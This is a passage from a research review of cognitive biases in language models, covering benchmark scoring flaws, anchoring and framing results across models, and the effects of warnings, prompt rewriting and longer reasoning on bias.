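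The numerical questions have only one anchor, so the index does not apply. Instead, Huang, Bie and colleagues pair 100 answers given with the anchor with 100 given without it, and average the relative difference:

$$\text{relative error} = \text{mean}\left|\frac{v_{\text{anchor}} - v_{\text{original}}}{v_{\text{original}}}\right|$$

A question counts as anchored if the relative error exceeds 0.2 and a *t*-test, a standard check for whether two averages differ by more than chance, is significant. But the relative error is above zero even when the anchor has no effect, because sampled answers vary. Suppose a model's estimate of a pelican's weight is 8 kg half the time and 12 kg the other half, whatever the slot machine shows. A quarter of the pairs then differ by 50 per cent and another quarter by 33 per cent, so the relative error is 0.21. The result then depends on the *t*-test alone, which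 can detect a shift of about 6 per cent with 100 pairs. A better measure would subtract the relative error between two sets of answers given without the anchor. Like the absolute index, this formula ignores direction, so an estimate that moves away from 114 scores as highly as one that moves towards it.

Knipper and colleagues use the simplest score, the share of a model's answers that match the biased option. They report one minus this share as "bias resistance". Since there is no control condition, the score has to be compared with chance, which depends on the number of options. Random guessing between two options gives a resistance of 0.5. Irrelevant answers also count as resistance. If a model gives 40 biased answers, 40 unbiased ones and 20 that address neither option, its resistance is 0.6, although half of its relevant answers were biased.

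### Threats to validity

New scenarios keep a model from answering the classic vignettes from memory, but a published benchmark can end up in the training data of later models. Malberg and colleagues ask others not to train on their tests, though running the generator again to produce new items is more dependable. Anchoring tests also need questions that the model can't already answer, because an anchor has little effect when the model can recall the answer. In one example, Knipper and colleagues mention 130,000 travellers and then ask for the population of Florida, which a capable model can recall.

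A related worry is that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were each tested on a benchmark they had helped to write. Malberg and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour GPT-4o, but expect the effect to be small because the templates leave the model little freedom. Excluding each model from the comparison on the benchmark it helped to write would remove this possible advantage.

Malberg and colleagues reverse the options in a random half of the tests, which stops a preference for early options from pushing the overall average in one direction. The preference still affects the score on each item, which matters when a researcher wants to compare items or has only five of them. Presenting every item in both orders and averaging the two scores removes much of this effect but requires twice as many runs.

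Too few answer options can hide a shift or exaggerate it. On a scale with steps of ten percentage points, a model that would move its estimate from 42 to 44 gives the same answer twice, while a move from 44 to 46 registers as ten points. These errors tend to cancel over many items, but not on a single one. Averaging doesn't remove the problem at the ends of the scale, where an anchor can't raise a control answer that is already 100 per cent. Researchers can ask for a free numerical estimate, choose items with control answers near the middle, or, as Malberg and colleagues suggest for future work, read the model's probabilities for all the options.

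Refusals and unreadable answers distort a bias score most when one condition has more of them than the other. If a model refuses mainly when the trigger is strong, the remaining answers understate the bias. In Kraishan's study, Qwen3-Instruct gave a quantity instead of an option number in 7.2 per cent of its replies, mostly on anchoring items, and Kraishan excluded these replies. Such replies can be hard to spot. On a scale where option 1 is 0 per cent and option 11 is 100 per cent, "10" could mean 10 per cent or option 10, which is 90 per cent. Labelling the options with letters would prevent this confusion. Huang, Bie and colleagues told the models that they could not refuse, used a small language model to extract the numbers, and dropped any question with fewer than 30 usable answers in a group. The instruction reduces the number of missing answers, but dropping questions means that different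 models may be scored on different questions. Reporting the exclusions for each condition, and recalculating the score on the least favourable assumption about the missing answers, would show how much those answers could change the score.

Taking only one sample per prompt inflates the average size of the bias score, |*s*|. A program that picks at random from 11 options has an average |*s*| of 0.36 if it answers each version once, but about 0.11 if it answers each version ten times and the score uses the averages. Kraishan took ten samples per prompt at a temperature of 1. Malberg and colleagues took one at a temperature of 0, which removes the randomness of sampling but not the sensitivity to wording.

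Huang, Bie and colleagues took 100 samples per condition, then discarded the highest and lowest 15 per cent to remove extreme estimates. Their description suggests that they ran an ordinary *t*-test on the remainder. If so, the test would give too many false alarms, because trimming makes the answers look less variable than they are. With normally distributed answers, the false alarm rate would be about 20 per cent instead of the intended 5 per cent. Yuen's test, a version of the *t*-test for trimmed data, corrects for this.

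More samples do not make up for too few items. Suppose that the scores of different items vary around the average for a bias with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that repeated scores on the same item also vary by 0.2. A researcher has five items with ten scores each. Treating the 50 scores as independent gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2 + 0.2^2}{50}} = 0.04$$

but the correct value is

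$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2}{5} + \frac{0.2^2}{50}} \approx 0.094$$

An average score of 0.10 looks significant by the first calculation but is well within the range expected by chance by the second. Even an unlimited number of samples would only reduce the standard error to 0.089. Kraishan avoids this mistake by averaging within each item, then testing the five item averages for each bias. With this method, a sizeable effect can miss significance when scores vary widely between items, as they did for loss aversion.

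### CogBias and its claim to ground truth

Huang and colleagues assembled CogBias from four existing datasets, one for each of four families of bias.

| Family | Source | Task | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Malberg and colleagues' 30,000 tests | Answer a scenario with and without a trigger | Change from the control answer |
| Information processing | CoBBLEr, 100 instances | Pick the better of two AI responses, shown in both orders | Share of choices that follow position |
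| Social | BBQ, 58,492 questions | Answer a question about two people, with or without the deciding fact | Share of "cannot be determined" answers when the fact is missing |
| Response | BiasMonkey, 1,760 questions | Answer an opinion question with the options in fixed or shuffled order | Share of first options |

CoBBLEr, by Koo and colleagues, tests language models as judges of other models' writing. BBQ, by Parrish and colleagues, covers stereotypes about characteristics such as age, religion and nationality. BiasMonkey comes from the survey questions that Tjuatja and colleagues used.

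Huang and colleagues state that all the tasks have computable correct answers, such as the result of Bayes' rule or a logically valid conclusion. This is true of BBQ. In one item, a gay man and a lesbian woman open an event for AIDS awareness month, and the question is which of them is HIV positive. The short version doesn't contain this information, so "cannot be determined" is correct. A longer version adds that the man had recently received a diagnosis, which makes him the correct answer. The stereotype score for the short versions is the share of answers that follow the stereotype minus the share that go against it. A model that follows the stereotype in 30 per cent of cases, goes against it in 30 per cent and answers "cannot be determined" in 40 per cent has a stereotype score of 0, even though it guesses in 60 per cent of cases. The guesses lower its accuracy, so both scores are necessary.

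The order test in CoBBLEr has a model choose between two responses shown in both orders. The choice should stay the same whichever response is better, so the test does not need a correct answer. The detailed scoring rule counts a model as biased if it picks the response shown first in both orders. A model that picks the response shown second both times depends just as much on position, and a complete score would include it.

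The claim fails for the response family. One item asks whether the average American family's standard of living will get better, stay about the same or get worse over the next 30 years. Nobody can compute the answer. What can be computed is how often a model would choose the first option if position had no influence, which is one time in *k* for *k* shuffled options and 36.8 per cent over the whole question set. Yet the "position independence" score takes 50 per cent as its ideal:

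$$1 - 2\,|p_{\text{first}} - 0.5|$$

A model that chooses the first option exactly as often as chance predicts scores 1 − 2 × 0.132 = 0.74, while one that chooses it half the time, well above chance, gets a perfect 1. Measuring the distance from 1/*k* on each question, where *k* is the number of options, would fix this.

In the judgment family, "accuracy" means agreement with the model's own control answer, so it measures consistency. A model that answers 50 per cent to every question has perfect accuracy, while a model that corrects a poor estimate after reading the treatment version loses accuracy. For the bandwagon tests, the scoring is reversed, because the two opinions swap labels between versions while the majority stays with label A. A model that always follows the majority therefore gives the same answer twice and scores as accurate. A model that keeps the opinion it prefers has to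 change its answer, and scores as biased unless someone recodes the labels first.

Huang and colleagues also apply three rules to judgment answers. Suppose that a model's answers to three items move from 40 to 50 per cent, from 50 to 40, and from 30 to 60. The baseline results use the average shift, here 10 percentage points. The general scoring scheme counts an item as biased only if the shift exceeds one option, as it does for one of the three items. In the experiments that alter the model's activations, any change counts, so all three items are biased. The 30 biases are not all expected to shift answers in the same direction, so human-like shifts on different biases can cancel out in the average if the factor *k* is left out.

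Huang and colleagues say the judgment dataset includes base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy, but neither is among Malberg and colleagues' 30 biases. Tasks that test these two would best support the claim that the answers can be computed. Adding medical-test problems with different disease rates would provide items with a true Bayesian answer.

Using one dataset per family also limits comparisons between families. Huang and colleagues classify framing as an information-processing bias, but their framing items are in the judgment dataset, and the information-processing score depends only on the order of two responses. If a remedy works for one family and fails for another, the reason may be the type of bias, the question format or the scoring rule. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test several biases in the same format and score them in the same way.

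## Which biases do models show, and are they the human ones?

The first experiments on this question used OpenAI models. In *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) gave GPT-3 classic scenarios from psychology and, as Kraishan recounts, found several human-like errors. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023, *Nature Computational Science*) compared successive GPT models on problems that invite a quick wrong answer. In one well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Earlier GPT models made this kind of error, but ChatGPT made it less often or not at all.

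This suggested that better training might simply remove human-like biases. Later surveys covered many more biases and models, and still found large effects.

### Two broad surveys

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models from eight developers, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. But with 1,000 tests per bias, even a slight average shift can be distinguished from chance, and several biases averaged below 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, including escalation of commitment at 0.07.

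The highest average, 0.54, was for information bias, but that test compares answers to two different questions and may not measure a bias at all. The tests for the framing effect (0.41) and anchoring (0.39) are sounder. All 20 models showed a framing effect in the human direction, and 19 showed anchoring in that direction. For some other biases, scores varied widely between models. In the test for in-group bias, the model rewards one of two people, one of whom belongs to its own group. The average score was 0.41, but GPT-4o scored 0 and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.85.

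The models showed two biases strongly in the opposite direction from humans. Investors tend to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost value, which is called the disposition effect. All 20 models preferred to sell the loser, and the average of −0.69 is the largest in the survey in either direction. Financial writing often advises investors to cut their losses, so the models may have learned that advice rather than how investors usually behave. Selling the loser is also not clearly an error, because the test gives only the recent change in price, and someone who expects trends to continue would also sell it. Status quo bias was reversed too, with an average of −0.42 and 18 models preferring change.

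Knipper and colleagues collected almost 2.9 million answers from 45 models. The share of answers that matched the biased option ranged from 17.8 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba. Averaged over models and prompt versions, the share was 53 per cent for representativeness (judging by resemblance to a stereotype), 47 per cent for framing, 37 per cent for anchoring, 17 per cent for availability and 12 per cent for confirmation bias. The figure for representativeness is probably too high, because the items include cases like the electrician and the therapist, where clothes are real evidence of a person's job.

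A model's measured rate of bias also depends partly on how much the prompt explains. When Knipper and colleagues added some context and restated the question clearly, the share of biased answers fell by 10 percentage points on the availability items but rose by 8 points on the items about overattribution, the habit of explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances.

Larger models were less biased in this survey, up to a point. Within the Qwen2.5 series, the biased share fell from 57 per cent at 0.5 billion parameters to 39 per cent at 7 billion and 31 per cent at 32 billion, but was no lower at 72 billion. Malberg and colleagues, however, found no clear relation between bias and either size or general capability. The difference may come from the questions. Many of Knipper and colleagues' items are easier for a model that is good at arithmetic or knows relevant facts, such as that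 flying is safer than driving, and larger models are better at arithmetic and know more. Malberg and colleagues' items describe invented business decisions, where extra knowledge helps less.

### Anchoring

Huang, Bie and colleagues found anchoring on 22 to 61 per cent of their SynAnchors questions, depending on the model. The highest figure is for Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the published percentages imply that this model gave usable answers to only two of the 60 comparison questions. The next highest figure, 57 per cent for Llama-3.2-1B, is more reliable.

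| Model | Anchored after a comparison question ("higher or lower than 2,500?") | Anchored after an irrelevant number (a slot machine) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

Both kinds of anchor worked on the small models. The irrelevant number had little effect on the most capable ones. Qwen3-235B shifted on two of 40 such questions, no more than false positives alone would produce. Comparison questions still anchored these models about a third of the time. Part of this remaining effect may be reasonable inference, since such a question can carry a hint. The effect is also weaker than in people, with an average anchor index of 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with the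 usual human range of 0.4 to 0.6.

Malberg and colleagues' anchoring test also begins with a comparison question, such as whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87 per cent. Kraishan reused five of these items on newer models and again found anchoring in every model, with an average shift of 16.3 percentage points. The evidence for anchoring is therefore strong when the model has to compare its answer with a number, but much weaker, at least for large models, when the number is plainly irrelevant.

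### Did newer models reverse the other biases?

Kraishan's experiment included the newest models in any of these surveys, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, though both already have successors. The others were DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Qwen3. Kraishan counts these as seven models because Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested both with and without reasoning. The models answered 30 of Malberg and colleagues' items, five for each of six biases. Kraishan collected ten answers to each version of an item. For the reasoning models, he repeated this with different limits on the length of their reasoning, which brought the total to 12,350 calls.

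Of the six biases, only anchoring ran in the same direction as in humans. The other five had negative averages, whereas Malberg and colleagues had found positive averages for all six.

| Bias | Malberg and colleagues: average of 20 models | Kraishan: average of seven models | Kraishan: 95% interval | Kraishan: corrected *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.39 | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | 0.037 |
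| Framing effect | +0.41 | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | 0.010 |
| Loss aversion | +0.33 | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | 0.256 |
| Confirmation bias | +0.15 | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | 0.227 |
| Availability | +0.11 | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | 0.256 |
| Escalation of commitment | +0.07 | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | 0.197 |

The *p*-values are adjusted for Kraishan's testing of six biases. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only anchoring and framing differ reliably from zero. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment were negative in all seven models, but each was tested with five items, so the choice of items could account for that. Availability was close to zero, and positive in one model.

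Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have made models overcorrect for bias rather than become neutral. On this account, models show no loss aversion because they have learned to choose the option with the higher average payoff, which leads them to prefer the gamble. This explanation fits these items only if the possible win is more than three times the sure amount. If the win is larger on some items than on others, that might also explain why results differ so much across the five items.

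Kraishan lists three differences in method that could explain the conflict with the earlier survey: ten samples per prompt instead of one, only five items per bias, and newer models. The number of samples is unlikely to reverse a clear effect, but the small number of items is a more serious concern. Kraishan argues that choosing items by chance would not produce the same sign in all seven models. But all seven answered the same items, so a peculiarity of those items, or of the scoring, could affect every model in the same way.

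The scoring is a likely culprit, because the two papers' formulas subtract in opposite orders and Kraishan may have left the direction factor unchanged. Suppose that a model rates a team 5 out of 7 on reading that 85 per cent of its deliveries arrive on time, and 3 out of 7 on reading that 15 per cent arrive late. This is the ordinary human framing effect. With a direction factor of 1, Malberg and colleagues' formula and Kraishan's give

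$$\frac{5-3}{5} = +0.40 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3-5}{6} \approx -0.33$$

These are almost exactly the averages for framing in the two papers. The other biases fit this explanation fairly well. Among the five reversed biases, framing and loss aversion have the largest scores in both papers, and availability and escalation of commitment have the smallest. Malberg and colleagues score anchoring by distance from the anchor, and a move towards a high anchor is positive under both formulas, so anchoring would keep its sign if most of the anchors were high.

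If the reversal is real, all seven models rate a team more highly after reading about its late deliveries, which is possible but surprising. Kraishan has released the scored data, so anyone can check whether the ratings rose or fell under the negative wording. Until someone does, the safest conclusion is that this kind of framing still shifts newer models' ratings by about a third of the scale, though the direction is uncertain. The items concern ratings of performance, so they do not test whether newer models would reverse their choices in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem.

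### Order effects

Huang and colleagues measured how often the order of presentation decided which of two AI-written responses a model chose. Among three models from 2024, the figure was 30 per cent of comparisons for GPT-4o-mini, 56 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B and 66 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B. Random choice would give 25 per cent under the detailed scoring rule, so GPT-4o-mini is barely above chance, while the other two models depend heavily on order.

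The same models did well on questions that invite a stereotype. When the text did not contain the answer, they correctly said so in 83 to 91 per cent of cases. On the judgement items, their answers shifted by an average of −2.7 to −7.7 percentage points when the trigger was present, although shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out in that average.

The order of a prompt can also affect what a model tells its users. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* tests five families of models on summarisation and news fact-checking. On average, the models emphasised earlier parts of the prompt in 10 per cent of cases and changed the sentiment of the source in 26 per cent. A change of sentiment could create a framing effect in the reader, who sees a more positive or negative account than the source gave. It isn't a framing effect in the model, since the study didn't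 compare the model's answers to two wordings.

### Models and people on the same questions

Most of these surveys compare models with a pattern from the psychology literature. Experiments that give the same questions to people and models compare the two more directly.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people on moral dilemmas in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. The models had a stronger omission bias than the human participants, meaning that they more often favoured doing nothing, even when action would have had better consequences. Most models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, a bias that the participants did not share and that seems to be peculiar to models. Such a model may answer "no" when a user asks whether to report a colleague, and "no" again when the user asks whether to keep quiet.

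The pattern is different for causal reasoning. Dettki and colleagues, who found that most models avoided one common human error about independent causes, also measured explaining away. Suppose that rain and a sprinkler can each make a lawn wet. If the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, it very probably rained. If the sprinkler was on, rain is less likely, because the sprinkler already explains the wet grass. The strength of explaining away is the difference between these two probabilities:

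$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{wet, sprinkler off}) - P(\text{rain} \mid \text{wet, sprinkler on})$$

Suppose rain and the sprinkler each occur half the time, each wets the lawn in 80 per cent of cases, and something else wets it 10 per cent of the time. If the lawn is wet, the probability that it rained is then about 0.89 when the sprinkler was off and 0.54 when it was on, a difference of 0.35. The difference was only about 0.1 in the students' answers and considerably larger in those of most models. No single value is correct for these questions, but the students' weak explaining away is a well-known human tendency that most of the models lacked.

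A model can lack these biases and still resemble people overall. Across the 11 types of question, the rank correlation between a model's judgements and the students' reached about 0.85. For example, both judged an effect more probable when more of its causes were present. Someone who looked only at the correlation might miss the differences in how such a model handles competing causes.

Dettki and colleagues also inserted irrelevant sentences into the prompts. Many models then explained away less, which brought them closer to the students. The students never saw these altered prompts, so we don't know whether the added sentences would have affected them too. The result suggests that a model may appear free of a bias only when the prompt contains no irrelevant text.

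The biases a model shows can also depend on the language. Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for availability and confirmation bias in English, Hebrew and Russian, and compared 1,521 answers from the models with 507 from people. The models did better than people on a task that required deduction from a rule, but made human-like errors on tasks that required heuristic judgement. The results differed significantly between languages and between models. Grander and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which ChatGPT-3.5 performed differently in English, Italian and Spanish.

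A bias score from English prompts may not apply to the same model in Hebrew. The size of the differences between languages is less certain than it would be with the same number of answers from different people, because repeated answers from one model are not independent.

### Which biases replicate

Anchoring is the bias found most consistently. Malberg and colleagues and Kraishan each found it in nearly every model they tested, in the same direction as in humans, and it also appeared in the other two benchmarks, which used quite different questions. The main qualification is that large models respond mostly to numbers they have to compare with their own answer.

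Models also show framing effects, but greater capability protects against only one form of them. On Knipper and colleagues' framing items, the share of biased answers ranged from 6 per cent for o4-mini to 87 per cent for Qwen2.5-1.5B. At least some of these items, such as the question about the two surgeons, put both frames in one prompt, so a model that converts the two figures to the same form will choose correctly. In Malberg and colleagues' test, each prompt contains only one frame, so the model cannot compare the two. GPT-4o's bias score on that test was 0.48, above the average for all the models.

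Models show order effects both when they compare texts and when they answer opinion surveys. These effects are only partly human, since people also favour early options in some written surveys. The strength of the effects varies greatly between models.

The evidence for confirmation bias and availability bias is weaker. They were the two least common biases in Knipper and colleagues' survey and had low average scores in Malberg and colleagues'. Confirmation bias scores also differed between models. GPT-4o scored 0, while Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, scored 0.72, so not all language models show the bias.

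Loss aversion is hard to judge because the tests in both large surveys don't separate it from other reasons for taking the sure amount, such as ordinary caution. A fairer test would compare a model's choices on gambles that have the same spread of outcomes but differ in whether a loss is possible.

The reversals of the disposition effect and status quo bias are large and consistent across models, but they come from one benchmark with one pair of templates for each bias. Other researchers would need to reproduce them with different scenarios before calling a preference for change a general trait of language models.

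## Do warnings or longer reasoning reduce bias?

Most people who use a language model can't change its weights, but they can reword the prompt or ask for more reasoning. Many of the remedies researchers have tried began as advice for people. *Could you be wrong* (2025) adapts one of these by having the user ask, after the model answers, whether the answer could be wrong. According to the paper, a model examines the information it has learned only if a prompt makes it do so in the text it writes.

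| Remedy | What happens | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The prompt names a bias or calls for careful thought | The model may give the trigger less weight |
| Restating the anchor | The model repeats every number before answering | The model may assess the number instead of starting from it |
| Independent criteria | The model works out how it would judge the question without the number | The estimate gets another starting point |
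| Considering the opposite | The model looks for reasons why its answer could be wrong | Evidence that the first answer left out may come up |
| Rewriting | The model removes the biasing material, then answers the new version | The trigger is gone |
| Self-correction | The model criticises and revises its answer, sometimes repeatedly | A later round may catch the error |

Only rewriting the prompt removes the anchor or frame that triggers the bias. With the other remedies, attention heads can still copy information from it, so the added text has to outweigh its influence.

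### Warnings

Huang and colleagues added short debiasing instructions to the CogBias prompts, and the results differed widely across the four families of bias. Position independence on opinion questions rose by 40.5 percentage points, and accuracy on questions that invite a stereotype rose by 5.9 points. When the models compared two AI responses, accuracy and position independence each changed by about one point. Accuracy on the judgement items fell by 4.4 points.

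The large gain on opinion questions may have little to do with the instruction. The researchers added a note saying that the options were in random order, but they also shuffled the options in that condition and kept the original order in the condition without the note. A model that expects living standards to get better might choose that answer wherever it appears. If "get better" is always listed first, the model always picks the first option and has a position independence of 0. If the three options are shuffled, it picks the first a third of the time and scores 1 − 2 × |0.333 − 0.5| ≈ 0.67, although position never influenced its answer. The comparison of AI responses is a better test because it measures position bias by showing each pair in both orders. In that test, telling the models to ignore the order made almost no difference.

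For the judgement items, the instruction was to think carefully, rely on objective facts and expected outcomes, and evaluate all options fairly. Accuracy, the share of treatment answers that match the control answer, rose from 17.7 to 24.3 per cent for framing. But it fell from 82.4 to 62.8 per cent for the disposition effect, and from 42.8 to 21.8 per cent for hyperbolic discounting, the habit of giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction interferes with rules of thumb that are useful in financial questions.

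The backfire could have other explanations. One is that the instruction doesn't tell the model what to ignore. In one item, the trigger is the recent failure of another company's diagnostic tool, and a model that relies on objective facts might give this failure more weight because it is one of the few facts in the prompt. The scoring could also be responsible. Suppose a model answers 40 per cent with or without the trigger, and the instruction to think carefully lowers both answers to 30 per cent. If the control prompt lacks the instruction, the model's 30 per cent is compared with 40 per cent and counts as inaccurate, although the trigger still has no effect. Adding the instruction to the control prompt would prevent this.

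Warnings about a specific bias have worked better, but in tests that favour them. Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, took 937 yes/no questions and added a hint towards the wrong answer. The hint was the user's own opinion, a recent news article, or the answer everyone else had supposedly given. QwQ, a reasoning model, classified the bias and wrote a warning, which the researchers placed after the hint. With the warning, average accuracy rose in all five models tested, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 were more accurate than they had been without any hint.

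Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues attribute this to more reflective reasoning. However, the hint was always wrong, so a warning against it reveals the answer to a yes/no question. A model that can answer 40 per cent of the questions and guesses the rest will be right 70 per cent of the time without a hint. If it chooses the opposite of the hint instead of guessing, it will be right every time. Making half of the hints correct would show whether the warnings improve the model's judgement or only make it reject hints more often.

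The method also depends on the model recognising the bias. On a 0-to-1 measure of classification accuracy, QwQ scored 1.00 for appeals to the majority but 0.12 for the user's opinion, because it often classified prompts containing that opinion as unbiased. The warnings were also least effective against this type of hint.

### Rewriting the prompt

In *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed self-help, a method in which the model rewrites a biased prompt before answering it. They built 13,465 prompts to test for several kinds of bias, and report that self-help reduced biased answers without hand-written examples of each bias.

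A single rewrite may not be enough if a prompt contains several biases. In *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025) therefore have the model repeat three steps until it finds no more bias. The model splits the prompt into sentences and decides whether each is biased, identifies the type of any bias it finds, and rewrites the prompt to remove it.

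They tested this on questions about central-bank statements, biomedical research and law, adding one or all of three cues that favoured the wrong answer, here called B. The first cue said that 70 per cent of the answers were option B, and the second that most people thought B was correct. The third threatened severe punishment for wrongly choosing A, but none for wrongly choosing B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three subjects and over prompts with each cue alone and with all three together.

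| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 44.0 | 47.9 | 51.9 | 57.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 56.9 | 57.9 | 57.1 | 57.8 |
| Warning | 51.7 | 59.9 | 60.2 | 61.4 |
| Revision after self-criticism | 37.5 | 57.8 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| Debate between several agents | 37.2 | 49.5 | 51.5 | 53.9 |
| Single rewrite (self-help) | 58.5 | 90.0 | 67.0 | 82.2 |
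| Three-step rewriting | 82.5 | 92.9 | 82.6 | 89.6 |

Rewriting was by far the most effective remedy. With GPT-4o, a single rewrite did almost as well as the full procedure, but GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model needed the extra steps. Without the check for remaining bias, GPT-3.5's accuracy on legal questions with all three cues fell from 78 to 43 per cent. Even so, most of the improvement came in the first round, which accounted for 26.9 of the 35.9 points GPT-3.5 gained on the central-bank questions.

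These figures probably overstate the benefit in ordinary use. Deleting a cue that is always wrong can only help, but a real prompt may contain a similar sentence that is true and relevant. If 70 per cent of the answers really are B, a model that can't otherwise decide should choose B, and ignoring the figure would be base-rate neglect. The threat of punishment is also a reason to choose B. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the punishment loses 9, A is the better choice only if the model is more than 91 per cent sure of it. GPT-4o answered only 4 per cent of the biomedical questions correctly when the prompt contained the threat, but it may have been following the stated incentives. A fairer test would include useful statements in the same form as the cues, and count how often the rewriting removed them.

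### Second thoughts and restated anchors

Huang, Bie and colleagues tested several remedies for anchoring on two fairly small models, using their SynAnchors questions. In the independent-criteria version, the model first generated up to 128 tokens on how it would assess the quantity if the prompt had given no reference value, then answered again. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model was anchored.

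| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B: comparison question | Llama 3.1 8B: irrelevant number | Qwen2.5 7B: comparison question | Qwen2.5 7B: irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 29.0 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| Instruction to think cautiously | 38.3 | 34.3 | 46.7 | 37.5 |
| Relevant background facts | 43.3 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| Request for a more accurate answer | 36.7 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 37.5 |
| Independent criteria | 19.0 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 50.0 |

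The general instruction to think cautiously didn't help on either kind of question. On comparison questions, independent criteria halved the anchoring in Llama and reduced it less in Qwen, by about six questions out of 60. But with irrelevant numbers, the criteria increased the number of anchored questions in both models. Perhaps having to set aside a reference value makes a model more sensitive to a number that would otherwise have had no effect.

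The scoring may also have produced some of these increases. The score for irrelevant numbers compares answers with and without the anchor. If the researchers added the remedy only to the prompts with the anchor, any change caused by the remedy would count as anchoring. This would explain why background facts seemed to double the anchoring in Llama. For a question about plastic waste, one of these facts was the number of UK households, which should change an estimate with or without an anchor. In the survey by Knipper and colleagues, which compares answers with fixed options, more specific prompts reduced biased answers by up to 14.9 per cent.

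Asking Qwen for a more accurate answer, which is similar to asking whether its first answer could be wrong, increased anchoring on comparison questions. The request adds no evidence, and the anchor and first answer remain in the conversation. Lyu and colleagues similarly attribute the poor results of self-criticism and debate to feedback from models that have read the biased prompt.

Further training on unbiased answers and DoLa, a method for choosing tokens, also had little effect. The training lowered the overall share of anchored questions from 34.7 to 33.3 per cent in Llama and from 40 to 37 per cent in Qwen. These figures understate any benefit, because Huang, Bie and colleagues kept the original results for the questions used in training. DoLa contrasts the predictions of an early layer with those of the last layer when choosing each token. It left the overall share unchanged or slightly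 lower in Qwen, and slightly higher in Llama.

Kraishan tested a shorter instruction on five anchoring items, telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five items, by an average of 1.5 per cent of the scale, but the reduction narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057). Even if the reduction is real, it is only about a tenth of the average anchoring effect in the experiment. Anchoring increased in DeepSeek-V3. Having the models repeat some other detail, such as the manager's job title, would show whether restating the anchor matters or any extra text has the same effect.

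### Does more reasoning mean less bias?

Dual-process theories attribute many human biases to fast type 1 judgements that slower type 2 thinking fails to correct. If a model's written reasoning worked like type 2 thinking, its biases should shrink as the reasoning gets longer.

But a different theory of anchoring gives little reason to expect this. According to the selective accessibility model, which Huang, Bie and colleagues discuss, comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor. Someone asked whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords may think of its long, ragged coastline and then reason from there. On this account, longer thinking helps only if it brings in other facts. The theory fits the finding that neither warnings nor incentives reliably reduce anchoring in people.

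Kraishan tested the dual-process prediction in four families of models, using the 30 items described earlier. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, he compared the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning can't be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3, so he compared them with related models that answer directly. Those related models also differ in their training, so the first two comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning better.

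The average magnitude of bias was slightly higher with reasoning in all four families. The overall difference was +0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95 per cent interval −0.010 to +0.074, *p* = 0.157). This is hard to reconcile with a substantial improvement across these items, but it does not establish that reasoning makes models more biased. The doubts about the direction of Kraishan's scores don't affect this result, because magnitude doesn't depend on the sign. A benefit for a single bias could still have been missed, since each had only five items.

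### Requested and actual reasoning

Many providers let users set a reasoning budget, usually a maximum number of tokens. A model may use far fewer tokens than the maximum, and some providers convert the budget to a different setting or ignore it. Kraishan sent all requests through OpenRouter, which forwards them to different providers, and recorded the average number of reasoning tokens each model used.

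| Model | Limit of 1,024 tokens | Limit of 4,096 tokens | Limit of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

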